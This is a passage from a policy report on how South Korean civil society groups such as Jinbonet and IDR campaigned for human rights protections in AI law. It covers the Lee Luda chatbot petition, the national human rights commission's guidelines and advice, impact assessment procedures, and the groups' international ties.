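The industry's argument is stronger for some uses than for others. A cancer patient may reasonably prefer the more accurate tool, even if no one can trace how it reaches its results. A welfare agency has less excuse for using such a tool because it is supposed to apply legal criteria, and a decision that no one can connect to those criteria is a bad one, however accurate the system is on average. Park makes a similar distinction and wants transparency about decision criteria for AI that affects people's rights, and about safety standards, tests and accident logs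 for AI that affects physical safety.

People can also hold a company accountable without understanding every calculation. Chang does not expect companies to publish their source code, which would expose trade secrets and mean little to most people. IDR instead wants regulators or independent experts to examine the system, and companies to keep proper records. Chang cites the Lee Luda chatbot case, in which the data protection commission asked the developer how many children under 14 were in its data. The company said it did not know because it kept no record, although no technical limit prevented it from keeping one.

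### IDR's broader account

Chang's 2026 account covers more than individual decisions. It sets out IDR's position, not a joint one with Jinbonet. It divides rights into three layers, which Chang illustrates with call-centre workers. The first layer is rights over data. Chang says the workers should know if AI is learning from their calls and be able to have those calls excluded. Korean law does not yet give them the right to exclude their calls, so Chang advises unions to negotiate for it. Some American unions have won agreements that employers will not use the content of calls to assess individual workers.

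The second layer covers rights over algorithms, including the right to an explanation, the right to refuse and the right to an alternative to the AI. The third covers rights concerning long-term effects. For example, AI may force call-centre staff to work at a machine's pace even if it handles their data lawfully and scores them accurately. Chang sees this as a question of labour rights and wants separate laws for fields such as work and health, written with people who know those fields.

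Chang takes the EU's directive on platform work as a model. It gives workers' representatives collective rights to information and a say. The directive also drops the requirement that a decision be *fully* automated, which Chang says weakened the position of drivers who sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola under EU data protection law.

The third layer is the least developed. A worker can demand an explanation of a score, but it is unclear what an individual could demand, or from whom, when a whole occupation changes. Chang acknowledges a related problem with refusal, since one person opting out does little about a system with collective effects. Sector laws and union agreements seem better suited to such problems than a longer list of individual rights.

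### The July 2026 bill

A bill introduced in the National Assembly on 20 July 2026 would add human rights protections and a rule against discrimination to the AI Framework Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act to establish human rights protections* (2026) listed it as under deliberation in August. The rule would cover the development and use of AI, so it could reach employers as well as developers. But rejected job applicants would struggle to use the rule if they didn't know that an AI system had graded their applications and couldn't find out how it did so.

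## What has Jinbonet done through Korea's human rights commission and international networks?

A human rights impact assessment could catch that kind of bias before anyone applies for the job, because assessors have to ask whom an AI system might harm. Jinbonet and its partners asked for such assessments in a February 2021 petition to the National Human Rights Commission of Korea (NHRCK). The NHRCK, a state body, investigates complaints and issues recommendations, but it cannot force a ministry or company to follow them.

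### The Lee Luda petition

The petition was about Lee Luda, a chatbot that the start-up Scatter Lab designed to talk like a 20-year-old student. The chatbot attracted more than 750,000 users, and Scatter Lab suspended it within a month of launch. Besides the hate speech, users complained that real names and addresses had appeared in their chats, according to The Korea Herald's *Civic groups file petition over human rights violations by chatbot Luda* (2021). The petitioners were Jinbonet, IDR, MINBYUN's digital committee, PSPD's public interest law centre and a coalition campaigning for an anti-discrimination law.

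They wanted the NHRCK to investigate and to recommend compensation for the victims, but much of the petition was about policy. Lee Gwan-ju, in *Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, lists what else they wanted the NHRCK to recommend:

- effective impact assessments, and audits;
- an equality act that could deal with discrimination by AI;
- a right to refuse profiling and automated decisions;
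- stricter rules on consent and on pseudonymised data, which no longer carries names but can still identify people when someone combines it with other data;
- guidelines that companies must follow when they use AI.

The NHRCK dismissed the petition. Chang told Kim Seong-yi in *The Rights of the "Affected person"* that it did so because Lee Luda is not human. Chang compared this to reporting a defective care robot to the consumer agency and being told that the robot is not a person. If that was the NHRCK's only reason, it was odd, since the petitioners objected to what a company had built and how it had used people's data.

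Other institutions later met two of the demands in part. In 2023 the National Assembly amended the data protection law to let people refuse some fully automated decisions. The petition was at most one reason for the amendment, since the EU already had a similar rule. In August 2025 a court ordered compensation for people whose data the chatbot's makers had used without permission.

### The guidelines of 2022

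According to Chang, IDR kept telling the NHRCK that it needed a position on AI, and the NHRCK then commissioned research. This research led to the May 2022 Human Rights Guidelines on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence. The NHRCK sent the guidelines to the prime minister, the science minister and the heads of the regulators for data protection, communications, competition and finance. It asked all of them to base their AI policies on the guidelines and change the law where necessary, and asked the science minister and regulators to supervise both public bodies and companies.

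The guidelines' basic principle is that AI must be compatible with human dignity and the right to pursue happiness. Cho's *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines* lists the other main headings: transparency and a duty to explain, self-determination, a ban on discrimination, impact assessments, and a system for grading AI by risk, with corresponding laws.

Much of this resembles the petition. Both include impact assessments, self-determination is close to a right to refuse automated decisions, and the petitioners had asked for guidelines. But Cho's summary doesn't include an equality act or compensation, and Lee's list of the petitioners' demands doesn't include risk grading.

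The petition's influence on the guidelines is harder to judge, because the NHRCK was already concerned about AI before Lee Luda existed. In 2020 its standing committee commented on a bill to promote the AI industry. Park Cheol-eung reports in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation* that the committee cited an Amazon hiring tool that marked women down, an American sentencing tool that rated Black defendants as more dangerous, and pornographic deepfakes of Korean celebrities. The committee also argued that opacity matters little when an AI system plays Go but a great deal when it makes judgements about people's lives.

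In 2020, however, the committee asked only for general principles on human rights and discrimination. The NHRCK took up impact assessments after the petition. Chang says IDR suggested them because Europeans were trying them out for AI and the NHRCK already had experience with human rights assessments at public institutions. The timing supports Chang's account on this point, but the NHRCK could have learned of the European work without IDR.

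Jinbonet may have had a more direct influence. Oh wrote for APC that Jinbonet activists took part in the research for the guidelines and for the assessment tool that followed. He does not name the activists or describe what they did, so they may have led the studies or contributed very little. If they did a lot of the work, Jinbonet can claim more credit for the guidelines but can't cite the guidelines as independent support for its views.

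### How an impact assessment works

The NHRCK advised on the government-backed AI bill in August 2023 and issued its assessment tool in May 2024. Civil society groups were meanwhile asking the Assembly to include human rights impact assessments in the AI law. The final Act has an article on them, although the article's title leaves out the words "human rights". Chang still counts the article as one of the campaign's gains.

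The gain is modest because Article 35 only requires a business that offers a product or service using high-impact AI to "make efforts" to assess its effect on people's basic rights beforehand. A company that makes no assessment may still comply, as long as it can say it tried. The article also gives businesses an incentive to do the assessment, since state bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been assessed.

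The science ministry explains the procedure in its guideline *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026). The company first describes the product, its purpose, the people it affects and whether they can reject or contest a result. Next, it works out how the system operates, from collecting data to making a decision, and writes scenarios, including unlikely ones, in which each part could do harm. It then matches each scenario with the constitutional rights at stake, judges how realistic it is and plans improvements.

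One of the ministry's examples is a hospital system that decides how urgently patients need treatment. The developers trained it on biased medical data, and it counts homelessness as a factor in urgency. It therefore steers a homeless patient towards an alcohol programme, and the treatment the patient needs comes too late. The assessor should record the danger to the patient's life and the effects on the patient's family, other vulnerable patients and doctors who receive bad recommendations.

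The company that offers the product does the assessment or hires someone else to do it. If a school buys software that grades its pupils, the supplier, not the school, is responsible for assessing the effect on them. The assessment should happen before the company offers the product. The ministry recommends another assessment if the product's main functions or the group of people it affects change significantly, but leaves that decision to the company. It also lets companies decide whether to assess products that were already on the market when the Act took effect.

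The written procedure is thorough, but the company judges its own product. The ministry suggests that developers, operators and the legal team write the scenarios together, with outside experts if the company wants them. It does not mention pupils or patients at this step. Chang argues, citing European research, that assessments work only if affected people take part. For example, pupils with a disability would notice at once that they use grading software differently, but the company that makes it might not.

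Chang also wants the NHRCK involved, and complains that the ministry keeps the budget and staff for assessments to itself and its agencies. According to Chang, the ministry understands security and technical safety but not social rights, and its draft rules considered only issues such as privacy and discrimination. The guideline is broader and lists the rights to life and health, freedom of occupation and freedom of assembly, among others, but it leaves out the right to form a union.

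The more striking omission is human dignity, on which the NHRCK based its own guidelines. The ministry tells companies to disregard it, because in constitutional law it only fills gaps that more specific rights leave. This makes the form easier to complete, but a company could miss a system that humiliates people without violating any right on the list. The ministry also limits the assessment to constitutional rights, while the law that governs the NHRCK defines human rights to include those in international treaties.

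### The advice on the draft decree

The NHRCK had another chance to influence the rules when the ministry published a draft of the Act's enforcement decree in November 2025. The commission issued its opinion on the draft on 21 December, a day before the consultation closed. On 29 December, Jinbonet and fourteen other groups summarised the opinion's eight points in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*.

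The NHRCK wanted the decree to define the high-impact fields in detail and to include, at a minimum, uses that other countries ban, such as emotion recognition at work and in schools. It also wanted duties to protect job applicants, patients and other affected persons.

It also objected that the heads of the intelligence service, the defence ministry and the police could decide which systems to exempt as defence or national security AI. If the police exempted a project like the intelligent cameras, the Act would not apply to it at all. The NHRCK wanted the national AI strategy committee to deliberate on such decisions.

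The draft imposed safety duties only on models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The groups said South Korea had no such model. The NHRCK proposed a threshold one-tenth as high, 10²⁵, which the EU also uses for its strictest duties on general-purpose AI.

The NHRCK's remaining recommendations were about enforcement. It wanted companies to keep documents on high-impact AI for ten years instead of five and to have to cooperate, where the draft required them only to try. Companies would check a system's intended purpose in the impact assessment and assess the system again before any significant change, and public bodies could ask to see the documents. The NHRCK also wanted to delete exceptions to government investigations that the Act did not authorise, and to give human rights experts a place on the strategy committee and a role in assessments and guidelines.

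The NHRCK asked for less than Jinbonet does on two issues. It wanted emotion recognition to count as high-impact, while the groups want a law that bans some uses of AI. It also wanted to limit the security exemption rather than suspend it. Part of the reason may be that a decree can add detail to an act but can hardly add a ban the act does not contain. The groups still endorsed the NHRCK's whole list. They had taken their own demands to the NHRCK in 2021, and they could now cite a state body that shared many of them.

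The groups doubted that the ministry would listen. It held a briefing on 24 December, two days after the consultation ended, and the groups inferred that the ministry held it to hear from industry. They admitted that nobody outside the briefing knew what the participants had discussed.

The ministry's later documents meet only some of the NHRCK's points, mostly as advice. One example is the line on affected persons in its guideline on operators' duties. The impact assessment guideline calls for companies to describe the product's purpose and recommends a new assessment after major changes, which is close to what the NHRCK wanted. But it still refers to the decree as a draft, so the ministry may have written these parts before it saw the NHRCK's opinion.

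Chang told the Heinrich Böll Stiftung in 2026 that the ministry had not consulted the NHRCK on impact assessments and that the NHRCK's views "were not reflected in the process at all". The second claim is probably too strong given the overlap, though there is no sign that the ministry changed a rule because the NHRCK asked it to. Chang also said that the strategy committee had very few members from groups representing citizens or workers, and that about 80 percent of its members were men. This suggests the government had done little about the NHRCK's request for a more balanced committee.

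### APC's grants and publications

Jinbonet's most productive international tie is its membership of APC, which has paid for some of Jinbonet's research and published it in English. Jinbonet wrote the South Korean chapter of the 2019 Global Information Society Watch, a collection of country reports that APC helps to produce. The theme was AI, and Jinbonet wrote about data protection because companies wanted looser privacy rules so they could train AI on personal data.

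GISWatch's *Data protection in the age of big data* (2019) describes how 2016 government guidelines let companies share customer data without consent once they had "de-identified" it. By August 2017, 20 companies had combined 340 million entries this way. Jinbonet and other groups filed criminal complaints against the companies and the agencies that helped them.

Their main worry was that such data can still identify people. Between 2011 and 2014, a pharmaceutical information centre sold details of 4.7 billion prescriptions to the data company IMS Health Korea. The company said the records were no longer personal because the patients' registration numbers were encrypted, but two Harvard researchers proved the encryption was easy to break.

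In 2018 the government backed amendments to let companies use pseudonymised data for "scientific research", including developing commercial products. Jinbonet thought the exception should cover only research that adds to public knowledge through published results. It also wanted rules on profiling and a fully independent data protection authority. Its campaign failed to prevent the change it most opposed, and the Assembly passed the amendments in 2020.

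APC then gave a grant, funded by the Swedish government's development agency, Sida, for a study of AI disputes in South Korea. The study, APC's *Controversial Cases on AI in Republic of Korea*, includes several cases less well known than Lee Luda. In 2019 the city of Seoul planned a "robot investigator" that would collect tens of thousands of social media posts and search them for signs of crime. It could have collected posts from people who lived outside Seoul and had only mentioned Botox. The city stopped the project after the data protection commission found it illegal.

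In 2021 the city of Bucheon developed a facial recognition system to track COVID-19 patients and their contacts on all its public cameras, and suspended it after foreign media reported the controversy. In another case, police fined a taxi driver for driving at 142 km/h in a car with a top speed of 110 km/h. The automatic speed camera had measured the speed of a vehicle in the next lane.

A collection of scandals cannot show how often AI goes wrong. The Bucheon case gives Jinbonet a reason to publish in English, because foreign coverage may have embarrassed the city into stopping, but nothing connects Jinbonet to that coverage.

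APC also funded the November 2023 forum on the groups' draft AI bill, which was the closest it came to funding domestic lobbying. But the Korean groups wrote the draft themselves and had already called for an AI law in their 2021 declaration, so the idea did not come from APC.

The largest publication is the February 2025 report. Chang wrote it with Lee Byeong-rok of the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union, Kim Ji-hee, who chairs a cooperative, and two people from Jinbonet, Oh and an activist called Heewoo. APC supported the report with a member grant, again with Swedish money.

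Besides policing and the AI Framework Act, the report covers public administration, schools and welfare. It found that nobody keeps a complete list of the AI systems that public bodies use. In April 2021 the interior ministry drafted a guide for officials who want to introduce AI, but it had still not adopted the guide at the end of 2024. The report recommends a public-sector AI register and human rights impact assessments. The register seems more urgent, because people can hardly question the assessment of a system they have never heard of.

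In schools, the main dispute was over the AI digital textbooks that the education ministry planned to introduce in 2025. Critics doubted that the textbooks would improve learning, and objected to how much data they would collect on pupils and how much they would cost local education offices. Teachers were among the opponents, and one of the report's authors works for their union, so the report is not a neutral source on this dispute. In welfare, the report examines systems that monitor older people's health, look for fraud and identify people who may need benefits. It raises concerns about how agencies obtain consent for the data.

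Oh wrote for APC that Korean groups wanted to contribute to global norms on AI by sharing their country's experience. The English reports let foreign readers follow that experience. But neither Oh nor APC names a law, standard or foreign campaign that has drawn on the reports.

### The forum with European groups

Jinbonet was also one of seven co-hosts of an online forum on 17 June 2025, where Korean and European groups compared their experience of big technology companies and AI. IDR ran the event and the Heinrich Böll Stiftung paid for it. About 100 people took part, according to the Korean civil society organisations' press release *국제포럼 &lt;빅테크, AI 그리고 인권&gt; 성료* (2025).

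The European speakers were less enthusiastic about EU law than Korean campaigners often are. Blue Tiyavorabun of the digital rights network EDRi said the AI Act had too many exceptions and did little about AI's environmental impact. Tiyavorabun also warned that deregulation threatened even the Act's existing rules. Five months later, the European Commission proposed postponing some of them. Matthias Spielkamp, a co-founder of AlgorithmWatch, said the Act had left invasive systems in policing and migration untouched.

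Jullaya Vorasuntharosoth of the consumer organisation SOMI described the group's collective lawsuits against TikTok, Meta and X. This was perhaps the most practical contribution for the Koreans, who find it hard to win redress for individuals. But Vorasuntharosoth warned that the new EU rules were still uncertain and that conditions differed between countries.

On the Korean side, the lawyer Lee Eun-woo proposed that Asian and European groups work together on global standards, and Chang called for an international consensus on regulating AI according to human rights. The organisers hoped the forum would lead to cooperation, but they announced no joint demand or campaign in their press release.

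The exchange seems to have influenced how IDR works. Chang told Kim that European groups had watched deregulation spread from environmental law to digital law and concluded that they needed allies in other fields. IDR began to work across fields for the same reason. In late March 2026, environmental, women's and digital rights organisations in South Korea formed a coalition called AI Civil Action, which has focused on the AI Framework Act. Chang attributes its creation mainly to problems at home, such as deepfake abuse and how fast government and industry were expanding AI.
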